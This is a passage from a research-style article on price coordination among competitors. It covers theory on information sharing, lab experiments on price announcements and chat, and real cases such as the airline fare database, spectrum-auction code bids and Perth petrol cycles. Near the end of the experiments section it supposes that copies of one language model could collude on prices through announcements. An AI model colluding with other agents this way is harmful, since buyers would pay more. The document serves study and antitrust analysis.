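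In Sugaya and Wolitzky's explanation, information about rivals also helps a firm cheat on them. They study cartels that divide the market, with each firm keeping to its home territory. Such a firm doesn't need its rivals' price and sales figures to set its own price, and it notices at once if a rival invades its territory. But it could use the figures to work out which rival's territory is worth raiding, and at what price. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, under these conditions, firms that see more of each other's prices and sales need at least as much patience to keep the arrangement going, and often more.

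One of their examples has ten firms, and demand in each market is either weak or strong. Suppose that demand stays the same from one period to the next 90 percent of the time. With the example's other numbers, the home firm charges 1.55 after a weak period and 1.95 after a strong one. An intruder that does not know which price to expect does best by undercutting 1.55, and earns 1.07 on average. An intruder that has seen the home firm's past prices and sales can pick the right price each time and earns 1.35, about a quarter more, so it is more tempted to intrude.

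Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, found similar behaviour in a real bidding ring. When the ring feared defection, it kept the planned winning bid secret from the members who were supposed to lose. A member that wanted to cheat then had to guess how low to bid, and might lose the auction anyway.

Wolitzky told MIT News that firms under investigation defend themselves by pointing out how little information they shared. This research weakens that defence, but it does not show that secrecy generally helps colluding firms. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove elsewhere that full transparency is best for colluding sellers when their products differ, they compete on price and demand is linear. Lee's market is closer to that case than to a divided territory, although its demand curve is not linear.

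### What an intermediary can pass on

Software that serves several competitors can control what each of them learns. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, analyse an intermediary that knows current demand, while the sellers see only each other's past prices and whatever the intermediary tells them. Sellers are most tempted to undercut when demand is high, because they would gain more sales. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) showed that sellers who know demand is high must therefore lower their price to sustain collusion, but an intermediary can avoid this by not telling them.

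Two sellers offer the same product and have no costs. At price p, buyers purchase s − p units, where s is equally likely to be 2 (a weak round) or 4 (a strong round). The discount factor is 0.6, and if either seller undercuts the other, both earn nothing in every later round. If the sellers know s, they can charge the monopoly price of 1 in weak rounds. In strong rounds the monopoly price is 2, but the highest price they can sustain is again 1, so their joint profit averages 2 per round. If they don't know s, they set their price for the average value of 3, charging 1.50 in every round and making an average joint profit of 2.25. Buyers then pay 50 percent more in both weak and strong rounds than they would if the sellers knew s.

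The best policy for the sellers is usually more selective. The intermediary tells them the exact level of demand when it is below some cutoff, and otherwise tells them only that it is above the cutoff. Prices then fall when demand is low but stay constant when it is high. In the main model, they are higher at every level of demand than under full disclosure. Requiring the intermediary to tell sellers everything would therefore help buyers, but requiring vaguer messages might not. With differentiated products and linear demand, however, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that full disclosure is best for the sellers.

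An intermediary with no information of its own has to rely on what sellers report. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, work out when sellers would report honestly if they set prices only once, and find that they never would if each has private information about its costs. A seller with low costs earns more on each extra sale, so it gains most when rivals charge high prices. If reports of high costs led rivals to charge more, low-cost sellers would have the strongest incentive to send them.

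Private information about demand is different because the intermediary can reward sellers that admit to weak demand by telling them more about what their rivals will do. This works only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average. With two sellers, no costs and a moderate response to each other's prices (a coefficient of 0.25 in their demand formula), the weakest demand at a price of zero has to be more than 80 percent below the average.

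Public statements are even less useful in this model. As long as prices exceed costs, every seller prefers whichever message makes its rivals charge the most, so nobody learns anything from the messages. Dai and Merotto's result suggests that banning public talk between one-time competitors would often take away nothing useful to them. The result does not cover sellers that compete repeatedly, who can use talk to agree on a plan and retaliation to enforce it.

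### Hiding prices from rivals but not from buyers

The theory gives a regulator more reason to hide prices than to ban messages, at least where sales are noisy enough that hiding prices makes collusion harder. But posted prices inform buyers as well as rivals. A shop that hides its prices from competitors will usually hide them from customers too, so customers can't compare prices and buy from the cheapest seller. There are ways to show prices only to buyers, but each has drawbacks.

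A marketplace could show prices to buyers immediately and to competing sellers a few weeks later. Competitors could avoid the delay by posing as buyers. Even if the delay worked, patient sellers could still collude, as the calculation above shows. The delay might even help them. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a 1991 result by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce in which releasing information late leaves less scope for cheating and so makes cooperation easier.

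Publishing only average prices hides each seller's price if there are enough sellers. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, quote the US Federal Trade Commission's advice that no participant should be able to work out another's data. With two sellers, each can work out the other's price from the average and its own. If four sellers charge 2.05 and one cuts its price to 1.60, the average falls to 1.94. The others can't tell who made the cut, but they can still respond with a trigger strategy, which punishes everyone. Buyers learn roughly what the product costs but not which seller charges least.

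Personal quotes conceal prices the most, because each buyer has to ask for a price and rivals see it only if the buyer shows them the offer. But asking takes time, so buyers compare fewer sellers, and a seller gains less business by cutting its price. Even sellers that do not collude may then charge more. Sellers that do collude can divide up the customers instead of fixing a price. Each would know if one of its regular customers bought elsewhere, so it would not need to see its rivals' prices.

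## Laboratory experiments with human sellers

Economists have tried to measure how much harder it is for sellers to settle on a high price when they can't talk, because theory doesn't predict the size of this effect. They pay people to act as sellers in small computerised markets, keep costs, demand and the number of sellers the same, and change what the sellers can say to each other.

### Silence, announcements and chat

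*The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) reports the most direct comparison. The experiment put 242 students into fixed groups of two, three or four sellers, who offered identical products to simulated buyers. A group's first 24 units cost 10 each to supply and any further units cost 54, which gives a competitive price of 54 or 55 and a monopoly price of 102. In each round, each seller chose a price and a maximum quantity to sell, then saw everyone's offers, sales and profits. Sessions lasted at least 40 rounds, with an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round after that.

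Some groups could not communicate. In others, each seller could announce a single intended price before each round, and everyone knew that the announcement was not binding. The remaining groups could chat in writing for 60 seconds before each round. In most groups, the sellers had equal costs, but in some pairs one seller had 18 of the 24 low-cost units and the other had 6.

The table shows average prices in rounds 21 to 40, after the sellers had time to learn. The percentages are shares of the gap between 55 and 102.

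| Sellers | No communication | Price announcements | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equal costs | 69.5 (31%) | 79.5 (52%) | 98.9 (93%) |
| Two, unequal costs | 63.0 (17%) | 70.6 (33%) | 99.5 (95%) |
| Three, equal costs | 56.3 (3%) | 57.7 (6%) | Not run |
| Four, equal costs | Not run | 59.2 (9%) | 93.4 (82%) |

Chat had a larger effect than announcements, by about 19 with two equal sellers, 29 with two unequal sellers and 34 with four sellers. Announcements had almost no effect with three or four sellers.

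The average for equal pairs combines very different outcomes. Of the 12 pairs that could make announcements, five settled on identical high prices and five stayed near the competitive price, apart from some failed attempts to raise it. Both sellers charged the same supracompetitive price in 45 percent of rounds with announcements, compared with 18 percent without. Neither this difference nor the rise in the average price is statistically significant in tests that treat each pair as one observation, so the evidence that announcements help even two equal sellers is at most suggestive.

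In unequal pairs, announcements raised prices by a statistically significant amount, but the two sellers charged the same high price in only about 15 percent of rounds and found no other stable pattern. Harrington and colleagues suspect that prices rose because of failed attempts to collude. With chat, most unequal pairs agreed on a common price near 102, and one pair took turns staying out of the market so that each earned the monopoly profit every other round.

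### Why a bare number achieves so little

Harrington and colleagues think announcements fail in larger groups because a seller that believes a rival's high-price announcement may still doubt that the other sellers believe it. This problem does not arise with two sellers, because the announcer has only one rival to convince. For unequal pairs, they point out that sellers may want to divide sales unequally and that a price announcement contains nothing about quantities. This explanation is less convincing, because those pairs could have charged the same price and split sales evenly, and both sellers would have been better off than under competition.

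Earlier experiments with three sellers also found weak effects. Holt and Davis published one in 1990, which Wellford (1993) describes in *Antitrust*, a survey for the US Federal Trade Commission. The sellers took turns naming "an appropriate price for the market this period", and the other two replied that they agreed or that the price should be lower or higher. Stable collusion did not develop. In a 1995 experiment, Cason found no discernible effect when sellers could announce one price per round, and a weak, temporary effect when they could revise their announcements for a minute.

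Cason and Davis (1995), in *Price Communications in a Multi-Market Context*, asked whether airlines do better because they meet on many routes. Three sellers competed in three markets at once, and each had a cost advantage in one of them. In five of the ten sessions, sellers could post and revise prices for two minutes before their final prices became binding. Prices stayed higher in those sessions than in the other five, but the sellers did not seem to develop a shared code. High prices appeared to depend more on some sellers tolerating undercutting by others. Moore and Taylor (2008), however, found lower prices in markets where sellers could send non-binding price signals.

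None of these channels let a seller attach a condition. A seller could announce 102 but not "102 for as long as you do", so it could not communicate the rewards and punishments in Harrington's if–then contract. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn found that collusion rose at first and then collapsed when messages could not express conditions, but fell at first and then recovered with unlimited chat. Experiments where sellers can announce only numbers are therefore a poor guide to earnings calls, where an executive can promise to follow a rival's price rise.

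### What people do with a chat line

In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) tested larger groups of sellers. The sellers had no costs, and the one with the lowest price won all the buyers, who would pay up to 100, so the competitive price was 0 or 1. Each group played 29 rounds without communicating and then 24 rounds with a minute of chat before each.

| Sellers | Average selling price in silence | Average selling price with chat |
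|---|---|---|
| Two | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| Four | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| Six | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| Eight | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Chat raised prices in all 24 groups. Groups of four gained the most from chat, because pairs already did fairly well without it and larger groups struggled to agree even when they could talk. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, also found that two sellers collude tacitly more easily than larger groups do when sellers choose quantities instead of prices.

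The silent groups did try to signal with their posted prices. Sellers in groups of eight asked 29 on average, although the lowest price, at which all the sales took place, was about 1. Fonseca and Normann attribute the difference to sellers signalling with high prices. These sellers gave up almost no profit by signalling, since a seller that stayed at 1 earned next to nothing anyway. Groups of four or more people still failed to collude, so the profit lost by going first, which holds sellers back in Harrington and Zhao's model, cannot have been their main obstacle. Uncertainty about what the other rivals would do is a more likely explanation.

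Once they could chat, most groups quickly proposed a price of 100, and 14 of the 24 charged it in the first round. They also used chat to repair agreements. On 19 occasions someone undercut a common price of 100, and in eight of them the group kept the price at 99 or above in the next round, often after complaints and an apology. Threats were rare. Some groups took turns winning all the sales at 99, and nobody broke that arrangement.

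Retaliation alone cannot explain this much cooperation. With eight sellers in this market, a trigger strategy can keep prices up only if the discount factor is at least 0.875, but after round 20 the chance of another round was 5 in 6, or about 0.83. Eight sellers who cared only about money should therefore have failed to keep prices up, yet prices averaged 55. Cooper and Kühn suggest that talk may also work through trust, guilt about breaking promises and a better understanding of the shared gain. If so, people may need the threat of punishment less than the theory assumes.

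Sellers who can talk to each other still need to see each other's prices to sustain collusion. Cason and Davis describe work by Davis and Holt in which sellers who talked face to face reached the monopoly outcome when all prices were public, but could not sustain it when they were able to give secret discounts, even though they could still talk. This fits the theoretical case for hiding prices.

Möllers, Normann and Snyder (2016), in *Communication in Vertical Markets*, studied a supplier that sells through competing retailers. The market moved about halfway to the monopoly outcome when the supplier could chat privately with each retailer, and all the way when all of them could chat openly together. A public channel can therefore coordinate firms better than private ones, because each firm knows what the others have heard.

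### After the chat is switched off

Fonseca and Normann also ran six groups of four in the reverse order, with chat first and silence afterwards. Prices averaged 89 with chat and 67 after it ended, compared with 6 in the silent rounds of groups that had not yet talked. Practice does not explain the difference, since groups of four that never talked averaged 3 in the first phase and 6 in the second. In one group, the average price was higher after the chat ended than during it.

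This result fits the theory, because these sellers had already settled on a price and could still see whether everyone kept to it. However, it comes from six groups and falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.055). Prices were also falling during the silent phase, so they might have reached the competitive level if the experiment had run longer.

A single conversation between sellers can raise prices. In *Communicating Cartel Intentions* (Andres and Bruttel, 2024), pairs of sellers played 20 rounds with at most one five-minute chat, between rounds 10 and 11. The chat raised later prices only if the sellers were very explicit about how they planned to behave. Prices rose further, to the monopoly level, when both sellers also saw on screen that the other had wanted to talk. If they saw that the wish was not mutual, the chat had no effect. In *Communication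 and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020), one exchange about future conduct let sellers divide a market almost perfectly, while sharing data on past behaviour raised prices only slightly.

So closing a channel that sellers have already used may do much less to keep prices down than never opening it. Fonseca and Normann conclude that courts that estimate a cartel's damage by comparing prices during the cartel with prices after its discovery will underestimate it if the later prices are still too high.

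### How far the results carry over

These experiments last only an hour or two, and forty rounds may be too few for three strangers to learn what each other's announcements mean. Airlines have had years to learn this. Harrington and colleagues note that real firms differ from each other far more than the unequal pairs of sellers in their experiment did, yet that announcements seem to have worked for airlines.

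Using students as subjects is probably less of a problem than it appears. Wellford reports that General Electric executives, stock traders and gas company executives generally behaved much like students in laboratory markets. The exception is how students respond to punishment. In a 1987 experiment by Gerety, students and prisoners were about equally willing to conspire when it was safe, but once there was a random fine, the students worried about its size while the prisoners focused on the low chance of being caught. Experiments with students may therefore overstate how well fines deter collusion.

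Most of the chat experiments had no fines, so sellers could talk in ways that would be illegal for real firms. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* found that sellers facing sanctions talked less explicitly about fixing prices, and that average prices were lower when the talk was less explicit. But weak sanctions may achieve little. In Andres and Bruttel's experiment, a pair that colluded faced an expected fine of only 2 per seller per round, against a profit of 50. A small cost of communicating can even help sellers. Andersson and Wengström found in 2007 that pairs reached higher and more stable prices when they had to pay to communicate, possibly because a seller who pays to send a message seems more serious.

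The buyers in the main experiments were simulated and bought whenever the price was low enough. Wellford cites evidence that prices are lower with human buyers, who sometimes refuse to buy. Simulated buyers also cannot use announcements to plan their purchases, so these experiments measure the harm that announcements might do but not their benefits.

The results for three and four sellers may be the hardest to apply to software. Harrington and colleagues argue that announcements failed in those groups because people could not be sure that everyone had understood a signal the same way. Copies of one language model are more likely to interpret the same announcement alike, so announcements that were nearly useless to three students might be enough for three such agents to collude.

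## Real markets where a channel was closed or opened

Real sellers have more time than students in a laboratory to find a way around a ban, and far more money at stake. Several times in recent decades, an authority has closed a channel between competing sellers or opened one by publishing their prices. An ideal test would close a channel in randomly chosen markets and leave it open in others, but these authorities mostly stepped in where they already suspected a problem. An investigation can also make sellers cautious before any ban takes effect.

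### How airlines negotiated through a fare database

In the late 1980s almost every US airline sent its fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which the large airlines owned. ATP passed the fares on to the other airlines and to the computer reservation systems that travel agents used. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al., Proposed Final Judgment* (1994), eight airlines used this database to bargain.

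Airlines sent in their fare changes at least once every working day. They could attach up to two footnotes to any fare, each with a short code such as "A" or "32". A footnote could contain a first ticket date, when the fare was supposed to go on sale, or a last ticket date, when it was supposed to end. Airlines did not have to keep to either date and often didn't.

An airline that wanted higher fares filed them with a first ticket date in the future. It gave all the fares in its proposal the same footnote code, so that rivals could see which ones belonged together. A rival that agreed filed the same increases with the same date, while one that wanted something different filed a counterproposal. The airlines often postponed the date for several weeks until every important carrier had agreed, and then all the fares rose on the same day. A Continental employee explained that the increases could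 be "delayed again and again" until every carrier cooperated. Nobody could buy the proposed fares yet, so no airline lost passengers by proposing them.

Last ticket dates helped airlines get rid of discounts. In April 1989 American offered cheap fares on a few of its daily flights between Dallas and Chicago. Delta responded by offering them on all its flights on that route. American then did three things:

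- It matched Delta on all its own Dallas–Chicago flights, but with a last ticket date only a few days away.
- It filed the discount again for two flights only, with a first ticket date in the future.
- It filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same footnote code and the same last ticket date.

A Delta employee called American's Dallas–Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta withdrew its discounts and filed new ones limited to two flights, and American cancelled the Dallas–Atlanta fares before their end date. Many travellers then paid up to $138 more for a round trip between Dallas and Chicago.

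These filings could convey a condition, whereas students in the laboratory could announce only numbers. American could use the same code on two routes to tell Delta, in effect, that it would stop discounting in Atlanta if Delta stopped in Chicago.

The fares were public, but in practice only the airlines could follow what they were signaling to each other. They ran programs that sorted the whole database by date and footnote code, while travel agents saw one route at a time and couldn't see the codes. Passengers gained little from the ticket dates, which were wrong 54 percent of the time.

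The department identified more than 50 agreements of this kind, which raised fares on hundreds of routes between 1988 and 1990. One agreement affected 400 routes. An economist working for the government looked at 29 of the agreements and estimated that passengers had overpaid by at least $11 million. No court tested these claims, because the airlines settled without a trial and without admitting anything.

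### What the decree banned and what it left

United and USAir settled in December 1992, on the day the government sued, and a court approved their settlement in November 1993. The other six airlines and ATP agreed to nearly the same terms in March 1994. The settlement, known as a consent decree, was to last ten years.

| Device | How it could carry a message | Rule under the decree |
|---|---|---|
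| First ticket date | Proposes a rise before anyone can buy at the new fare | Banned: every fare shown must be on sale now |
| Last ticket date | Proposes the end of a discount, or marks a cut as punishment | Allowed mainly for sales advertised to the public and for matching another airline's sale |
| Footnote codes | Link fares on different routes | No empty footnotes, and no two codes for the same information |
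| Fare codes | Could contain a rival's initials | May show only the class and conditions of the fare |
| A higher fare filed beside an identical cheaper one | Shows an intention, since nobody would buy it | Banned if communication is its only purpose |
| Press statements | Announce a rise | General remarks allowed, but no dates and no amounts for particular routes |

The decree thoroughly restricted messages between airlines but left posted prices alone. Airlines could still see each other's current fares and respond with any real fare they liked. The Department of Justice accepted that some coordination was inevitable, since airlines have to publish their current fares widely to sell tickets. It aimed to remove the extra coordination that the dates and codes made possible.

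### What happened to fares

Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Prices fell in response to the investigation and rose again after the settlement, while airlines sold fewer tickets in the affected markets. The importance of multimarket contact, meaning how often the same airlines meet on different routes, also declined and then recovered. Miller concludes that the case had at best a temporary effect on collusion.

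Fares fell while the airlines were under investigation and rose when the decree was in place. If the ticket dates had been essential to coordination, fares should have fallen once the airlines lost them. Fear of the lawsuit may have held fares down until the settlement removed that fear. The airlines may also have found another way to coordinate. Miller's comparison cannot easily separate these explanations. It may also understate the effect of the case, because an airline under investigation might have been careful on all its routes, including the comparison routes.

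Another early test, *Causes and Consequences of Airline Fare Wars* (Morrison and Winston 1996), found no significant change in how often fare wars occurred after March 1994. It studied 487 busy routes from 1979 to 1995 and counted a fare war whenever the average fare on a route fell by at least 20 percent in a quarter. This is weak evidence, because the study covers less than two years under the decree and has no unaffected routes for comparison. The effect to expect from the decree is also unclear. Morrison and Winston thought it might make fare wars rarer, but they could have become more common if airlines found it harder to coordinate, or to explain that a price cut was only a punishment.

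### The weekend substitute

The airlines found another channel within months. McGraw Hill's textbook case study *When is Price “Signaling” Really Price Fixing?* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 30, 1993, that many airlines were by then raising fares on Friday night and lowering them again on Monday if rivals had not followed. United and USAir had settled seven months earlier, and the other six airlines were not yet bound by any decree. Some airlines openly described the weekend increases as their way of working within the settlement.

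Passengers could buy these fares, so a ban on announcing future fares did not cover them. The fares cost the airline very little. If a weekend brings in a twentieth of the week's sales, even the lone leader in the four-seller market, which loses 77 percent of its profit while it waits, would give up less than 4 percent of the week's profit.

The newspaper followed fare increases on three consecutive weekends. The first two lasted. On the third weekend, many airlines raised advance-purchase fares by 5 percent, then reversed the increase on Monday because some competitors had not matched it. Travelers who bought tickets at the raised fares that weekend paid 5 percent more than they would have on the Friday before or the Monday after.

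An airline can use a weekend increase to propose a fare, but it can't easily use one, as it could a footnote code, to offer a concession on one route in exchange for a concession on another. The decree therefore probably made complicated deals harder. Miller's results suggest that the airlines were soon able to bring fares back up without them.

### Messages in the last three digits

Bidders in US spectrum auctions also found an unintended channel for communicating with each other. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use radio frequencies, and the bidders are mostly phone companies. Colluding bidders keep prices low because they are buyers, but like colluding sellers, they have to agree on who gets what and punish anyone who doesn't comply.

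Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, studied an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered three licences, called D, E and F, in each of 493 local markets. Bidding took place in rounds, and every licence stayed open until a round passed with no new bids. After each round the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran into the millions, so the last three digits barely changed the price but were enough to identify any of the 493 markets.

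US West and McLeod, for example, both wanted a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. They outbid each other there for several rounds. In round 59 US West bid $313,378 in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the highest bid, $287,000, since round 24. McLeod had to pay $345,000 to get Waterloo back. It still bid again for Rochester, so US West bid $62,378 in Marshalltown, Iowa, another of McLeod's markets. McLeod bought its way back into Marshalltown and left Rochester to US West.

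Only six of the 153 bidders regularly used such codes or retaliated in this way, but they won about 40 percent of the spectrum, measured by population covered. On the D and E licences they paid $2.50 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for everyone else. Some of that gap reflects the markets they bought in. *Collusive Bidding Lessons from the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, a set of slides on the same research, puts the difference at 36 percent on the D and E licences and 18 percent on the F licences.

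It is less clear that the signals caused these savings. When Cramton and Schwartz looked only at licences that a bidder won after warning off a rival, prices were about what they would have predicted without signals. They argue that bidders probably signalled where competition was unusually strong, and that a known willingness to retaliate can lower prices even where nobody retaliates. Both points are reasonable, but the six bidders could also have differed from the others in ways the data do not show, such as being better at choosing licences that few others wanted.

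### Closing the digits, then hiding the names

The FCC's remedy was click-box bidding. From its sixteenth auction on, bidders had to choose from a short menu of bids, typically nine, instead of typing an amount. With nine options, a bidder would need a sequence of three bids to identify one of 493 markets, and each bid could leave it with a licence it didn't want.

Bidders could also retaliate without coded digits, because the timing of the bids and the bidders' names made the message clear enough. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe an example from a 2006 auction with click-box bidding. T-Mobile had been the highest bidder for Hawaii since round 55 when a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile retook the lead in Hawaii. In the same round it bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had led since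 round 62 and where T-Mobile had never bid before and never did again. Cavalier retook the lead in Columbia in the next round and made no further bids on Hawaii.

Bidders were already using retaliatory bids before the codes disappeared. According to the slides, the 1996 auction had more than 90 code bids and more than 55 retaliations. Cramton and Schwartz point out that the meaning of a retaliatory bid is often clear without a number attached.

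The FCC had considered hiding bidders' names in the 2006 auction, but decided to keep them public if competition looked strong enough. It measured competition by dividing the amount of spectrum the bidders were together eligible to buy by the amount on offer. The ratio was 3.04, above the threshold of 3, so the names stayed public. In the next big auction, in 2008, the FCC published only the highest bid on each licence and kept the names secret until the end. Under those rules, T-Mobile would have known that somebody had outbid it in Hawaii, but not which bidder to punish or where to do it.

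Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions between 1995 and 2008 to see whether suspicious bidding became rarer as the rules tightened. They looked for retaliatory bids and jump bids (bids far above the minimum), and measured how often companies bid straightforwardly. They conclude that the new rules did limit tacit collusion, but acknowledge that the comparison is limited because the licences and the phone industry also changed over those years. Part of the result follows directly from the rules, because the bidding menu caps jump bids, typically at 80 to 90 percent above the previous bid.

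Hiding bidders' names was a more practical remedy here than it would be in a shop. The FCC is the only seller and sees every bid anyway, so it loses no information by hiding names from rivals. MetroPCS still objected, arguing that to reassure their lenders, smaller companies need to know who else is bidding. Cramton, whose slides had recommended anonymous auctions when competition is weak, argued in a letter on behalf of AT&T that anonymity would make the 2008 auction less efficient.

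### When one petrol chain lost its view of the others

The Australian company Informed Sources ran a service that collected prices from petrol chains and gave each chain its rivals' prices throughout the day. Australia's competition authority took the company and its subscribers to court in 2014. Under the settlement, one large chain, Coles Express, left the service, the others stayed, and consumers also gained access to the data.

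In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos, Lewis and colleagues studied a natural experiment in which Coles lost access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals. Price competition weakened afterward.

One possible reason is that a chain that can't follow its rivals minute by minute is effectively committed to its price for a while. Rivals that can see this price and know it will last risk less by charging a little more. The slow chain can anticipate this and set a higher price. This is ordinary price leadership, which doesn't require a threat of punishment. It is therefore compatible with the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where unequal information hinders collusion by weakening that threat.

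The case does not show what would happen if every chain lost the service. It is also hard to close a channel completely in this industry. Petrol stations display their prices on roadside signs, so Coles could still find out what its rivals charged, though more slowly and with more effort.

### When an authority publishes prices

Some authorities have opened a channel instead, usually to help buyers compare prices. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to encourage competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices of those grades rose 15 to 20 percent within a year.

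The study has no clean comparison group, so Albæk and colleagues checked whether a building boom or a shortage of capacity could explain the price increase. Neither explained much. They think publication itself weakened competition. Concrete firms had been giving individual customers confidential discounts, and a discount is much less attractive to offer when competitors will read about it. This fits Davis and Holt's laboratory finding about secret discounts.

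Chile's government put petrol stations' prices on a public website in stages, so Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, could compare places with and without the policy. Margins rose by 9 percent on average, and rose most where drivers made little effort to search for cheap petrol. Petrol stations in Perth also used a government price service to coordinate.

In Israel, by contrast, store prices fell by 4 to 5 percent relative to comparison groups after a rule required the large supermarket chains to put all their in-store prices online from 2015. *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising*, by Ater and Rigbi, used several comparison groups that the rule should not have affected, including prices in the chains' online shops, which customers could already see. Newspapers and television used the published prices to compare the chains, and the cheaper chains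 advertised the results.

The three cases differ in how much the new information helped buyers compared with sellers. Danish builders could already ask a few local firms for quotes, but the firms could not see each other's discounts, so publication mostly helped the firms. Chilean drivers could already read prices on station signs, and only those who checked the website learned more. Israeli shoppers had no practical way to compare a trolley of forty items across chains, whereas a chain could always send someone to check prices in a rival's store. Publication therefore gave shoppers new information and probably gave the chains much less.

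The products differ too. The OECD's *Unilateral Disclosure of Information with Anticompetitive Effects* (2012) notes that firms can coordinate more easily on the price of a single uniform product than on hundreds of prices for different ones. Concrete and petrol are close to uniform, but a supermarket sells thousands of items. Comparing the three countries therefore can't show whether the buyers or the products mattered more. The Chilean study is more informative because its stations all sell much the same petrol. The variation within Chile suggests that buyers' behaviour matters even when the product barely differs, although areas where people search more may differ in other ways.

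A regulator can therefore partly predict the effect of publishing prices. If buyers already know roughly what they need to know and sellers don't, publication is likely to raise prices. A website that few customers visit can do harm for the same reason, since competitors still have a strong incentive to read it.

### From private talks to public statements

In the airline case and the auctions, an authority closed one channel. Cartel enforcement instead makes all private talks between competitors riskier, and may push firms towards public statements.

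*Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism* (Bourveau, She and Žaldokas, 2020) found that US companies began to publish more detail about their customers, contracts and products in their financial reports as enforcement against cartels became stronger. Harrington cites the same study as finding more statements on earnings calls that could help competitors coordinate. He also cites *Private Communication Among Competitors and Public Disclosure* (Kepler, 2021), which found that public disclosures can replace private communication.

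These studies show a tendency across many companies but can't establish that any particular company was signalling to its rivals rather than informing investors. An airline's practice of raising fares every Friday and lowering them on Monday is much easier to interpret. The speed of the switch is also harder to measure here, because companies publish their accounts only a few times a year, while the airlines' weekend fares appeared within months of the first settlement.

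## Real sellers and software that signal through posted prices

The airlines' weekend fares followed years of bargaining through a database, but petrol stations in Perth, Western Australia, seem to have reached a common pricing pattern through their prices alone. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) traces how this happened, using about 1.6 million daily prices that cover every station in the city from 2001 to 2014.

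### How Perth's petrol stations settled on Thursdays

A state programme called Fuelwatch requires petrol companies to submit each station's price for the next day by 2 pm. The government publishes the prices half an hour later, and stations must charge them for 24 hours from 6 am the next day. When companies choose a price, they can see all their rivals' past prices but not the ones chosen for the same day. A company that raises its price too early can't lower it for a day.

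Petrol prices in Perth moved in cycles. Stations raised them by about 11 cents a litre in one day, then undercut each other a little every day until the next rise. Before April 2009, the rises could come on any day of the week, and a cycle lasted one to five weeks. BP, the largest chain with about 22 percent of the stations, usually restarted the cycle when an outside shock interrupted it.

| Period | What BP did | What its main rivals did |
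|---|---|---|
| April–July 2009 | Raised prices at all its stations on Wednesdays | Raised theirs on Thursdays |
| August–November 2009 | Kept to Wednesdays, so its prices were 10 to 15 percent above its rivals' for two days a week | Caltex switched to Fridays and the others followed |
| December 2009–February 2010 | Switched to Fridays | The cycle became unstable |
| One week in March 2010 | Skipped Wednesday and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday | Caltex, Coles and Woolworths all moved to Thursdays the following week |
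| One week in mid-2010 | Skipped Wednesday again, after leading at some of its stations in the weeks between | Caltex rose on Thursday, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday |
| 2011 to mid-2012 | Skipped Wednesday in five more separate weeks | Coles and Woolworths now rose on Thursday without a lead |
| From August 2012 | Stopped leading | All four chains rose on Thursdays |

Byrne and de Roos interpret the skipped Wednesdays from mid-2010 on as experiments. The first showed that two of the chains still needed someone to go first, so BP led again the next week and tried another skip months later. The process took more than three years of mostly weekly cycles, far longer than the laboratory experiments.

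BP also found a cheaper way to lead price increases. In 2009 it raised prices across its whole network a day early, but by January 2011 it did so at only 12 to 16 stations, which were enough to show rivals the new price. It also began to rotate these stations so that none became known as expensive. In at least 90 percent of weeks, each rival chain's typical price on Thursday was exactly what the leading BP stations had charged on Wednesday.

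The chains also came to share a rule of cutting prices by exactly 2 cents a day between rises. BP tried this between April and June 2009 and returned to it in March 2010, when the others adopted it too. Because the cuts were fixed at 2 cents a day, or 12 cents over six days, a higher price on Thursday meant a higher price on every other day. BP gradually raised its Wednesday margin over the wholesale price from 14.2 cents in March 2010 to 17 cents in July 2012.

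Perth's average margin was 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterwards. Some of that increase was national. Perth's margin rose 3.49 cents more than margins in other Australian cities, or only 1.00 cent more if the comparison starts in 2003 instead of 2009. The local increase was therefore probably much smaller than a doubling, but still 19 to 64 percent.

Common costs explain little of this, because the margin already excludes the wholesale price, and wholesale costs did not predict when BP ran its experiments. Better demand forecasts probably wouldn't lead four companies to the same two-cent cut. Simple price matching explains more, since a chain that copied BP's Wednesday price would have charged that same price on Thursday. But it doesn't explain why the chains still raised their prices together after BP stopped giving them a price to copy. From August 2012, 91 percent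 of their stations' Thursday prices were within 2 cents of the median.

*Calendar synchronization of gasoline price increases* lists similar weekly cycles in other Australian cities, Norway, the United States and Canada, so a weekly cycle is not suspicious by itself. The sequence of trials and responses in Perth is stronger evidence. Byrne and de Roos can't rule out phone calls between the companies, but companies that had chosen Thursday by phone would not have needed three years and a failed trial to settle on it.

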